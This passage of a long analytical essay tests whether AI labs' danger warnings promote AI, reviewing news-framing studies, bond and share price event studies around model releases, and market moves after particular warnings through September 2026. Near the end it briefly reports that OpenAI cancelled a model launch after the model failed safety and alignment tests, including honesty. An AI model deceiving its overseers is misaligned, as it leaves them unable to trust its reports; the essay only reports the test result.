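
Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 and 2022, and also compared the tone of articles across types of source. One article can appear in several rows of this table.

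| Someone cited in the article | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Expert outside companies | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Activist | 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The difference was largest between articles that featured only people with a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers developing it, and articles that featured no such people. Benefits were the main focus of 71% of the first group and 12% of the second. This doesn't prove that quoting a developer makes an article more favorable, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest may have no reason to.

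Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38% in the New York Times were still mainly about drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, used human coders to record who offered each interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, published between November 2020 and November 2022. Journalists offered 63% of the interpretations, business people 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%.

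Zai and colleagues then tried to answer the same question with software, which ranked politicians first, at 33%. But the software counted any person or organisation that was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they had expressed a view. Large automated studies are therefore better at identifying topics than at identifying who said what.

These results count against the promotion claim, at least for the period before ChatGPT. If companies were using fear to sell AI in 2021, there was little sign of it in the newspapers. Criticism there came mostly from politicians, activists and people who had left the companies, and a company warning about its own product would have been an unusual source. But the frontier labs' best-known warnings came in 2023, after both samples ended.

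*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Germany, examined the sources in ten newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and entrepreneurs appeared almost equally often, so the complaint that business drowns out science was exaggerated. But most of the expertise came from building AI, often at AI companies, and few people independently assessed how well the technology worked, which is a serious gap when a lab announces a frightening model.

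### Danger and capability in the same article

For the promotion claim, it matters whether warnings also describe AI as powerful, and researchers have rarely counted how often they do.

In *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) analysed 55 articles published up to May 2023 that mentioned both ChatGPT and education, 44 from Canada's Globe and Mail and 11 from The Economist. The theme of overwhelming capability appeared in 27 of them, and a theme combining vulnerability, fear and existential risk appeared in 19. Pedersen doesn't report how many articles contained both themes, so the overlap could be anything from none to all 19.

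Bareis, in *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, argues that promises of salvation and warnings of apocalypse together created the excitement about chatbots. The study draws on company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. One example, which combines danger with capability, is Sam Altman's description of the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the "most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". But Bareis chose examples to explain how the hype worked, so they don't show how common this combination was. The study also defines hype as opportunistic exaggeration, which assumes the motive that a critic of the labs would need to prove.

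The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons presents it as powerful as well as dangerous. The researchers warn against dismissing such coverage as mere hype.

Counting human-like language, such as saying that a machine "thinks" or "wants", would be a misleading way to measure how capable news coverage makes AI sound, because writers also use such language for convenience or criticism. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* started with 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, and narrowed them down to 1,631 that were mainly about language models. About 46% of these presented a model as doing things of its own accord, but only 9% described it as having a mind. Some of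 the human-like language repeated company claims, and some was just shorthand. Some was hostile, as when a writer called chatbots "bullshitters", a human-like description that doesn't make them sound like a good investment.

### Telling hype from accurate reporting

A coder can easily count words such as "revolutionary". Deciding whether AI deserves the word is much harder, and most coders don't try.

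Vicsek and colleagues define a period of hype as one with both extravagant language and rising coverage. Their coders, who generally agreed with one another, looked for grand, positive expectations, such as comparisons with fire or electricity, and for statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was more common than hype. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a period of hype in these newspapers.

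This method measures enthusiasm, and enthusiasm can be accurate. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the sample ended. A New York Times article about the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson was probably right about Watson, but predictions of only small steps from AI in general have held up badly. One of the study's examples of hype, a November 2021 prediction that AI "will change the world", has held up rather well.

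*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) found that British newspapers presented both big data and generative AI as revolutionary. Reporters seem to use the word whenever a technology is new, so readers can learn little from it about whether generative AI is different.

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) proposes a stricter test, under which a claim is hype if neither sound experiments nor mathematical theory support it. This test is at least based on evidence, but almost every forecast would fail it, including a forecast that AI will stall, because nobody can run an experiment on the future. The evidence also changes. Thais gives claims about the reasoning abilities of language models as examples of hype, and says that safe self-driving cars are not imminent. AI has since proved new mathematical theorems, and driverless taxis carry paying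 passengers in several American cities.

Thais may have judged the evidence of the time fairly. A good coding scheme would therefore record both whether the evidence supported each claim on the day of publication and whether the claim came true. The evidence is hard to judge years later, when the coder already knows whether the claim came true. It is also hard to judge at the time, because a coder whose knowledge is six months out of date may mark an accurate report about a new model as an exaggeration. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied were more than three years old when the results came out.

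Danger claims are also hard to classify because researchers disagree about which are reasonable. The Reuters Institute's article on uncritical coverage lists "killer robots and wild claims about possible future existential risk" as sensationalism, but a coder who thinks the risk is real would not classify claims about it that way. Vicsek and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only positive expectations as hype, but they suggest that later studies include "doomsday hype", in which writers expect very rapid progress and catastrophic results.

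### Effects on opinion, use and funding

Pedersen writes that hype got people to adopt generative AI, which is the promotion claim in its simplest form. But the evidence consists of newspaper articles, without data on who read them or what those readers did next. ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release. Many of them may have tried it because a friend sent them a poem it had written, and newspapers may then have covered it because so many people were using it.

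Ryazanov and colleagues show that Google searches about AI surged after the launch, alongside the tenfold rise in coverage. The product itself could have caused both. Even if coverage rose a week before use did, journalists might only have received the company's announcement first. To test whether coverage affects use or investment, researchers would need coverage to change for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a strike at a newspaper or an election that pushed AI off the front page. They could then see whether use or investment changed among the people who missed the stories.

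Few studies of AI news measure its effects on readers. Vicsek and colleagues argue that coverage matters because shared expectations influence investment and regulation, but they don't measure either. They also note that audiences rarely adopt a newspaper's view completely, and that newspapers and officials influence each other. Ryazanov and colleagues cite other research which found that describing AI in human terms doesn't necessarily make people trust it more.

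### Advice to journalists

In autumn 2022 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism. They warned reporters against comparing software to people, illustrating articles with robots, repeating a company's claims as neutral facts, and mentioning limitations only in passing. Later advice is similar. The Constructive Institute asks Danish media to give more space to limitations and to companies that don't use AI, and Vicsek and colleagues recommend quoting more people from civil society, government and critical research.

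Most of this is sensible, but it guards only against overstating what a product can do. A reporter who always stresses limitations will be right about a weak product but may badly understate a strong one. Quoting more activists would probably make coverage more critical, judging by the eight articles that cited them, but it wouldn't supply the independent testing that Lüders and colleagues found missing. For a story like Mythos, the most useful source is a security researcher who has tried to reproduce the flaws.

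I know of no good evidence that such guidance changes reporting. Coding the same three American newspapers again and comparing them with the articles from before Kapoor and Narayanan's list would not isolate the list's effect, because ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the list and changed the coverage far more than any checklist could. A fair test would give the guidance to randomly chosen reporters and compare their stories with other reporters' stories about the same announcements.

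## Statistical studies of how markets price AI news and AI risk

Since ChatGPT appeared, economists have studied how share and bond prices move around AI news. Prices show what investors did, which can't be learned from a study of the newspapers they had the chance to read. Most of the news in these price studies was the release of a new model, from which investors learn much more about what AI can do than about how dangerous it is.

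### Government bonds around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked for investors' beliefs about AI in the market for US government bonds. A government bond pays the same sum whether or not AI transforms the economy, so its price mostly reflects how investors value future money, not what they expect companies to earn. Economists usually express that price as a yield, the yearly return from holding the bond until it matures, which falls when the price rises.

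The study covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before the release. Some outsiders see models early, but the week's early access that the testing organisation METR had to GPT-4.5 is too short to explain a fall that began so far ahead.

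Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a fall this large was likely to happen by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often a set showed a movement as large. This works only if the timing of releases within a year is close to random. Labs may hurry to answer one another's releases, so another test keeps the real pattern of dates and shifts the yield data relative to it by up to 199 trading days in each direction. That test needs a long stretch of data after the last release, so it excludes models released after 7 July 2025.

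Some releases disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI became earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of a bond-market movement at least as extreme as the real one if releases made no difference, corrected for the number of bonds tested. Researchers usually treat a probability below 0.05 as statistically significant.

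| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Sliding test, 15 days | Sliding test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that suggested faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that suggested slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell around releases that made forecasters expect faster progress and did not move measurably around the rest. The evidence is good for the shorter window and weaker for the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around the releases that raised expectations, but the fall was no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or trios were left out. The check was necessary because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model were both released on one of the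 dates, 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds for safety.

The simple theory of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish predicts instead that progress towards transformative AI raises interest rates. Under that theory, falling yields mean that a release made investors expect slower growth, or made them think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

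Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. A probability can't fall below zero, so if it explained the whole decline, investors must have put the yearly chance of extinction or abundance at 2.9% or more before ChatGPT came out. Hardly any of them can have thought so. Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they leave several other explanations open:

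- AI's gains may go to owners of shares and not to buyers of safe bonds, as in Caleb Maresca's model.
- The gains may go to rich households, which save a large part of any new wealth and put some of it into bonds.
- Faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts, so that investors accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against this.

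None of these explains why yields did not rise after the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect those releases weren't really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones.

A growing fear of extinction should push yields up, so these results show no sign that better models frightened bond buyers, though a stronger force in the other direction could have hidden some fear. Changing odds of extinction or abundance can't be the whole explanation, because they cancel out when we compare two assets that pay on the same date, yet ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected bonds. The most likely reason is that investors came to expect less inflation.

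### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that study are closed, meaning the company keeps the model's weights (its learned numbers) private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and others. Its sample includes 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open.

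Fifteen trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points, while after an open release they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero. An earlier version of the first study implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, a puzzlingly large drop when yields averaged about 4.25%. The drop is less puzzling if open releases pushed yields back up, because AI releases as a whole may then have hardly changed interest rates.

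The difference between open and closed releases holds in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise after open releases is less certain and in some tests hard to distinguish from the general trend. Some releases also came close together. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its open R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Google and OpenAI released closed models on 30 and 31 January. For most of the weeks after these releases, yields were responding to all three, if they were responding to any. Björkegren separates the effects by assuming that they add together.

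The two papers also disagree about which releases matter. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell when forecasters came to expect faster progress. Björkegren divided releases the same way and found no clear difference. Dividing them by how good the model was, how close it was to the best available, or whether an open model was Chinese showed no clear difference either. A few dozen releases can be divided into two groups in many ways, and some of those divisions will produce a striking difference by luck. Plenty of models have been released since the studies ended, and applying both divisions to them would test whether the differences hold up.

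Björkegren mentions two possible explanations for the result and doesn't choose between them. Open models could raise yields by encouraging ordinary companies to borrow money and build their own systems. They could also raise yields if investors expected a catastrophe and saved less. Opponents of open models, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called releasing them "sheer catastrophe", could read the result as support. Borrowing seems more likely to me, because it doesn't require bond traders to share Yudkowsky's views.

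### Shares around model releases

The promotion claim is about money for AI companies, so share prices test it more directly than bond prices do. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor Nvidia's share price moved clearly away from its usual path around the 30 releases, whichever way the forecasts went.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did find an effect by measuring exposure to AI differently. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models and handles roughly 2% of the world's use. The records cover 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from January 2024 to April 2026. Each week, the researchers combined the growth in tokens, spending and users into one index, then estimated how closely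 each company's shares had followed it over the previous 13 weeks.

The fifth of shares that tracked AI use most closely later earned 0.60% a week more than the fifth that tracked it least. For 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the first group gained 1.7% more than the second between the release day and five trading days later. Adjusting for known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was significant only at the looser 10% level. The response was weaker for 36 releases by other companies.

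Even in weeks without a release from the five leading developers, the exposed shares earned 0.34% more than the least exposed. Investors seem to have learned about AI gradually, from its use as well as from announcements.

Borri and colleagues also checked whether their index merely measured publicity. Google searches for artificial intelligence explained only 2.7% of its weekly variation, and removing that part left the gap in returns almost unchanged, at 0.58% a week. This is modest evidence against attention alone driving the returns on these shares. But search counts include both people frightened by an open letter and people looking for a chatbot, so we can learn little from them about the effect of warnings in particular.

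The most exposed firm in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software for mobile apps, and the most exposed industry was retail. High-tech companies averaged close to zero, and some chipmakers were among the least exposed, so the exposed shares are not simply those of AI companies. This may explain why Nvidia showed no effect in the earlier study. It also makes the result a poor test of the promotion claim, because an investor who heard that AI was terrifyingly powerful would be unlikely to respond by buying shares in retailers. Thirteen weekly returns are also very few for estimating a company's exposure, and the two years of data come from a boom.

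### Companies that could be hurt by AI

Companies can suffer from the failures of AI that they use but did not build. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, asked whether investors began to worry about this when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They sorted about 1,800 American companies outside the technology sector by their ESG scores, which rating agencies award for environmental, social and governance performance. The scores dated from October 2022, so ChatGPT could not have influenced them.

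From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the fifth of companies with the worst scores lost 2.9% relative to what the market's movements would predict, and the fifth with the best scores gained 1.0%. This gap of about 4 percentage points shrinks to about 3 after controlling for industry, size, debt and other characteristics. Most of the gap comes from the worst fifth, and companies with excellent scores did not do measurably better than average ones.

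Poor scores mattered mainly for the roughly 17% of companies with high AI exposure, meaning those above the median in the growth of their AI-skilled staff, the share of their work that AI could do, and their stock of data. Being in the worst fifth made no measurable difference for other companies, but AI-exposed companies in that fifth lost an additional 4.8 points. Only the social part of the score had a clear effect. Within that part, the rating for privacy and data security had one of the strongest effects, though it was available for only 576 companies.

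Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors feared rare disasters such as data leaks and discrimination lawsuits. Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts more for badly rated companies, but the price of insurance against a crash in those companies' shares rose more. The scores seem to measure something relevant, because better-rated companies were less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023 and 2024. If AI was the worry, the rise in insurance prices should have been larger for companies with more AI exposure, but it was not. Ceccarelli and Wang put this down partly to a smaller sample and noisier data.

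The study's biggest weakness is that it rests on one event. The period it covers ended on 14 December 2022, the day the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by half a percentage point, and badly rated companies may have been more sensitive to the increase. The gap was also too small to distinguish from zero on the day after ChatGPT's release and grew over the following two weeks. A slow response is plausible because people discovered ChatGPT gradually, but the longer period gave other news more time to affect share prices. The role of AI exposure is the best evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since a general fear of higher rates would have hurt badly rated companies whether or not they used AI. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because companies with a lot of data and AI staff may also respond differently to interest rates.

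The later returns on these shares are also open to interpretation. Ceccarelli and Wang calculated that, among AI-exposed companies, buying the worst-rated fifth and betting against the best-rated fifth returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024, compared with 16% among less exposed companies. They see this as the reward that investors demand for holding risky shares. It could also mean that investors had overreacted in December 2022, or that companies which worried less about privacy did well in a boom. Only 211 companies counted as AI-exposed, so each side of the bet contained about 40.

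### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Ceccarelli and Wang also studied an event that resembled a warning: the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within five days. Press reports attributed the dismissal to disagreements over safety and the pace of development. Because it revealed no new product, Ceccarelli and Wang treat it as news about AI's risks alone.

Companies with low ESG scores again did worse. From the day before the dismissal to two trading days after it, returns were 0.47 percentage points lower for each standard deviation lower a company's ESG score was. The worst-rated fifth returned 0.8 points less than the middle fifth, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. As with ChatGPT's release, the scores mattered more for companies with high AI exposure.

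None of these studies comes very close to testing a warning, though this one comes closest. The board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it and said nothing in public about AI being dangerous. For a few days, it also looked as though the leading supplier of AI might collapse, which would have worried its customers even if they had no fear of the technology. The sample has no technology firms, so the result doesn't show whether the affair helped or hurt the companies that make AI.

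It does suggest that investors distinguish between careful and careless users of AI, since careless companies fell behind careful ones. This should not have happened if talk of danger simply made everything connected with AI more attractive.

### AI risk in the Wall Street Journal

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examines news about risk instead of product releases. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained a word for AI and a word for risk. Shen used software to group the articles' vocabulary into 18 topics, and kept the 14 with enough articles about real harm from AI. Shen then used software to match those topics with seven kinds of risk defined in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. This produced daily measures of news about privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental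 harm.

Shen then asked whether the market prices each kind of risk. Economists say the market prices a risk when shares sensitive to it earn a different average return, because investors want to be paid for bearing it. A risk can therefore matter to investors even if nobody can identify a day when it made prices fall.

Only the misinformation measure passed. Shares that tended to rise with misinformation news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares that tended to fall with it, after adjusting for the usual patterns. In a second kind of test, the misinformation measure was significant in all 30 versions that Shen tried, while the other three measures were never significant. The result also holds for the years before ChatGPT.

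But the label is misleading, because the measure rests on a single topic that is mostly about elections, government policy and the regulation of AI. It peaked when the EU passed its AI Act, when the US issued executive orders and when technology firms made voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise as good news, a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer, and suggests that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when the rules are unclear. That is possible, but Shen reached this interpretation after seeing the results. New laws can also worry investors, and the measure doesn't show whether they welcomed or feared a given law.

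There are also statistical reasons to doubt the result. Without the adjustments, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month and not distinguishable from zero. When Shen measured shares' sensitivity to the news again the following month, the gap between the most and least sensitive groups had shrunk by about 95%. It is hard to see why investors would demand a steady extra return for a risk that almost disappears within a month.

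The study did not test the kind of warning that started this debate. The catalogue has a category for the safety and failures of AI systems, which would include loss of control, but the matching software gave it no weight in any topic. The collection does contain such articles, including one about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, but they fell into topics that more closely resembled other categories.

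### From price movements back to the news

*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) starts with movements in prices and then looks for the news, whereas the studies above start with the news. It first measures how much the shares of major American AI companies fluctuate together. It then excludes events that shook every industry at once, such as a banking crisis, to leave those that shook only the AI industry. Finally, Campos-Martins examines what happened on the remaining days.

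According to the paper's abstract, the answer was acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing products, and AI regulation and policy. Warnings are not on the list, though they could have contributed indirectly by encouraging governments to regulate. Volatility also measures only how much prices moved, so it doesn't show whether investors liked the news.

This approach has a great advantage for studying warnings because nobody has to decide beforehand which ones were important. If open letters regularly moved AI shares, their dates should turn up without anyone looking for them. But the approach would miss a warning that changed prices only slightly, or one that attracted some investors and drove away as many others.

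### Capability events and warning events

Apart from Altman's dismissal and the policy news in Shen's and Campos-Martins's work, these studies are about capability events, meaning news of what AI can do, such as the release of a better model. A warning event is news of someone's opinion that AI is dangerous, with no change in the products. None of the studies tests an open letter, a resignation or a safety statement as such.

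Ceccarelli and Wang's figures suggest that the release of a working product and a quarrel over safety can affect share prices differently. Around ChatGPT's release, companies with high AI exposure, which were ready to use the technology, gained 1.9 percentage points more than similar companies without it. Around Altman's dismissal, the exposed companies as a group did 0.4 points worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Two events can't establish a rule, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that news of AI's dangers attracts investors as much as news of its capabilities does.

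Supporters of the promotion claim could argue that evidence about model releases is relevant because warnings work by carrying news of capability. This is partly right, since a warning could hardly attract investors by hinting at new capabilities if they ignored such capabilities completely. But the effect of a release is probably an upper limit for the effect of most warnings, because a release lets investors see what a model can do instead of taking somebody's word for it. A possible exception is a lab's warning about a model that outsiders can't yet try.

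We can't extract the effect of warnings from the existing studies either, because some warnings came too close to model releases. The open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, within 15 trading days of GPT-4. Altman's dismissal came two weeks after xAI's first Grok model and four days before Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Andrews and Farboodi's method attributes any effect these events had on bond yields to the models. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 avoids this problem, since no release in their sample falls within 15 trading days of it, but Nvidia's news that day makes the date unsuitable for a study of AI shares.

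A proper study would need many warnings, because ordinary market movements hide the effect of any single one. Borri and colleagues needed 29 releases to detect an adjusted difference of 0.9%, and only by the looser standard of statistical significance. If warnings had half that effect and prices were equally noisy, detecting it by the usual standard would take well over a hundred warnings. The researchers would also have to choose the warnings before looking at prices and include forgotten ones.

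## How share prices moved after particular warnings

Nobody has yet run that larger study of warnings. But on several days since August 2025, shares moved sharply after a particular message about AI, and financial reporters connected the two. These cases show which companies gained and lost, and sometimes the timing makes one explanation more likely than another. Reporters write about such days because prices moved, so the cases can't show how often a message about AI affects share prices.

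### August 2025: AI as a disappointment

The earliest episode involved messages questioning the excitement about AI, so it is a useful comparison for later warnings. Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. It based this on interviews at 52 organisations and a review of about 300 public projects, which is weak evidence for such a precise figure. At about the same time, Sam Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, though he also called it the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

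On Tuesday 19 August, Nvidia fell 3.5%, the chip designer Arm about 5%, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software, more than 9%. Microsoft and Meta lost 1% to 2%. The S&P 500 fell 0.6%, so part of Nvidia's loss was in line with the wider market. If Nvidia's shares usually move twice as far as the index, a fall of 1.2% would have been normal, and the abnormal return was about −2.3%.

The timing suggests that the MIT report contributed more to the AI sell-off than Altman's remark did. His remark was in the press by Friday 15 August, but AI shares moved little that day or on Monday, when news of the report began to spread widely. Investors also had other concerns. A well-known short seller, who profits when a share falls, was arguing that Palantir was worth a fraction of its price, which had more than doubled since January. Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell was due to speak about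 interest rates on Friday 22 August. When he hinted that rates would come down, the S&P 500 rose 1.5%, more than twice what it had lost on the day of the AI sell-off.

If news that AI disappoints lowers the price of AI shares, then belief in AI's power was keeping that price up. That supports the part of the promotion claim about capability, but not the part about danger, because the news that week was not about AI being dangerous.

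### February 2026: a story about mass unemployment

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a memo called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as though by an analyst in June 2028. In the story, AI works extremely well. Companies replace office workers with it, the workers stop spending, unemployment passes 10% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. AI agents do people's shopping and always find the cheapest option, which ruins companies that depend on fees and customer habit, such as card companies and delivery apps. The memo described itself as a scenario, not a prediction.

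The next day American Express and DoorDash each fell by about 7%, and IBM fell 13%. The S&P 500 lost about 1%.

IBM's fall probably had little to do with the memo. On the same Monday, Anthropic advertised Claude's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that ties many banks and governments to IBM's mainframe computers. President Trump had also announced a new worldwide tariff over the weekend, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones, and that could account for much of the fall in the index. The tariff is a poor explanation for the falls in American Express and DoorDash, which the memo had named as victims. A tariff on imports should not hurt a card company or a food delivery app more than it hurts most other firms.

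The memo was a piece of fiction about 2028 and contained almost no new facts, whereas rational markets, in MacKinlay's account of event studies, respond to news. Either the memo made investors notice a risk they had neglected, or they were already nervous and it gave them a reason to sell. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because software companies' share prices had already been falling for weeks.

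Chen's model predicts that a warning about lost jobs will make AI shares more attractive, because owning them insures people against losing income to AI. On the day of one warning, investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace, but chipmakers' shares did not rise by a comparable amount.

### March and April 2026: Mythos

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos reached investors twice, first on Thursday 26 March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement where anyone could find it online. The draft described a model far ahead of others at cybersecurity tasks and warned that such models might soon exploit software flaws faster than defenders could repair them. On Friday the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each fell about 6–7%. The S&P 500 fell more than 1.5% that day, as the war with Iran pushed up oil prices, so the wider market's fall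 accounts for perhaps a quarter of their losses.

Investors apparently expected the AI to defend against attacks as well as carry them out, replacing existing security products. Otherwise the fall in these companies' share prices is a little odd, because better hackers should increase demand for security software.

A product launch the previous month suggests that the frightening language was not needed to make share prices fall. On 20 February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for flaws in a customer's code, and presented it as an ordinary product. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 8%, slightly more than they did after the leak.

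When Anthropic officially announced Mythos on 7 April, it named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its partners, which should have reassured their shareholders. That evening the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, and nearly all shares rose the next day. Software and security shares fell again on 9 April, and reporters blamed Mythos, but it was hard to separate the announcement's effect from the market's swings over the war.

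Anthropic itself had no public share price. Private investors valued it at $380 billion in February and, according to a funding announcement listed in Anthropic (2026), at $965 billion on 28 May. The Mythos announcement came between the two valuations, so an increase of that size is what one would expect if the promotion claim were true. However, rapid sales growth could also have produced it without a frightening announcement. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

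### September 2026: extinction, then a slowdown

Two warnings from inside Anthropic came within a week of each other in September 2026, and investors seem to have treated them very differently.

The first warning was Jacob Coxon's resignation, which Evan Hubinger publicly supported. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked people in finance whether the talk of extinction bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, said "No", and explained that whether a company might end civilisation does not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue. Peck also reports the argument that the danger could help AI companies, because firms and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

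This is the strongest version of the claim that warnings promote AI, and it makes sense for warnings about hacking. A bank that fears AI-assisted attackers can buy an AI that checks its software. The claim makes less sense for warnings about extinction, because buying an AI product would not protect the bank from that.

Other people Peck spoke to were less cheerful. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a share of the company and dilute theirs. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024. His concern fits Ceccarelli and Wang's finding that investors marked down companies prone to data leaks and lawsuits. None of Peck's four interviewees said that fear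 of extinction had led anyone to sell, but four people chosen by a reporter may not represent investors in general.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent monitoring of models during development, industry-wide rules, and global regulation, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay.

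Stock markets were closed until Monday. In Seoul, the memory chip maker SK Hynix closed down more than 6% and its rival Samsung more than 4%. In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10%. In early trading in Europe, ASML, which makes the machines that make advanced chips, fell more than 5%, and Infineon more than 7%. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which sell electrical equipment to data centres, fell too.

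New York was more interesting. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, gives prices from late that morning:

- Nvidia was down more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell between 5% and 6%. An index of chip companies had lost almost 6%.
- Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%.
- Amazon was down about 1.6%, much less than most of the chipmakers.

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending. If AI stops improving so quickly, Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres, keep earning money from the ones they have, and end up with more cash. Amazon did something similar with warehouses after the pandemic.

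Investors had other reasons to sell that morning. Oil had passed $108 a barrel after attacks by the Houthis, the yield on ten-year American government bonds had touched 5%, and the Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates that week. All of this is bad for shares in general, and especially for companies that build data centres with borrowed money, but it doesn't explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The slowdown does, so it probably caused at least the difference between the two groups, and possibly all of the chipmakers' fall.

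Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no lab had announced a halt to training. The analyst Dan Ives thought that rivals, including Chinese labs, would use any pause to catch up. Prices can move even if most investors share these doubts. If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, its shares would fall 3% if investors' estimate of the probability of a slowdown rose by just ten percentage points.

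This episode fits the claim that warnings promote AI less well than any of the others. The head of a frontier lab issued a very prominent warning, his main competitors endorsed it, and the market value of much of the AI industry fell. SoftBank's fall is especially relevant because its stake in OpenAI made it one of the closest listed equivalents to a frontier lab. The companies that gained did so because investors expected them to spend less on AI.

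### The model that OpenAI did not release

About two weeks later OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more costly step than publishing an essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. The news broke on 28 September.

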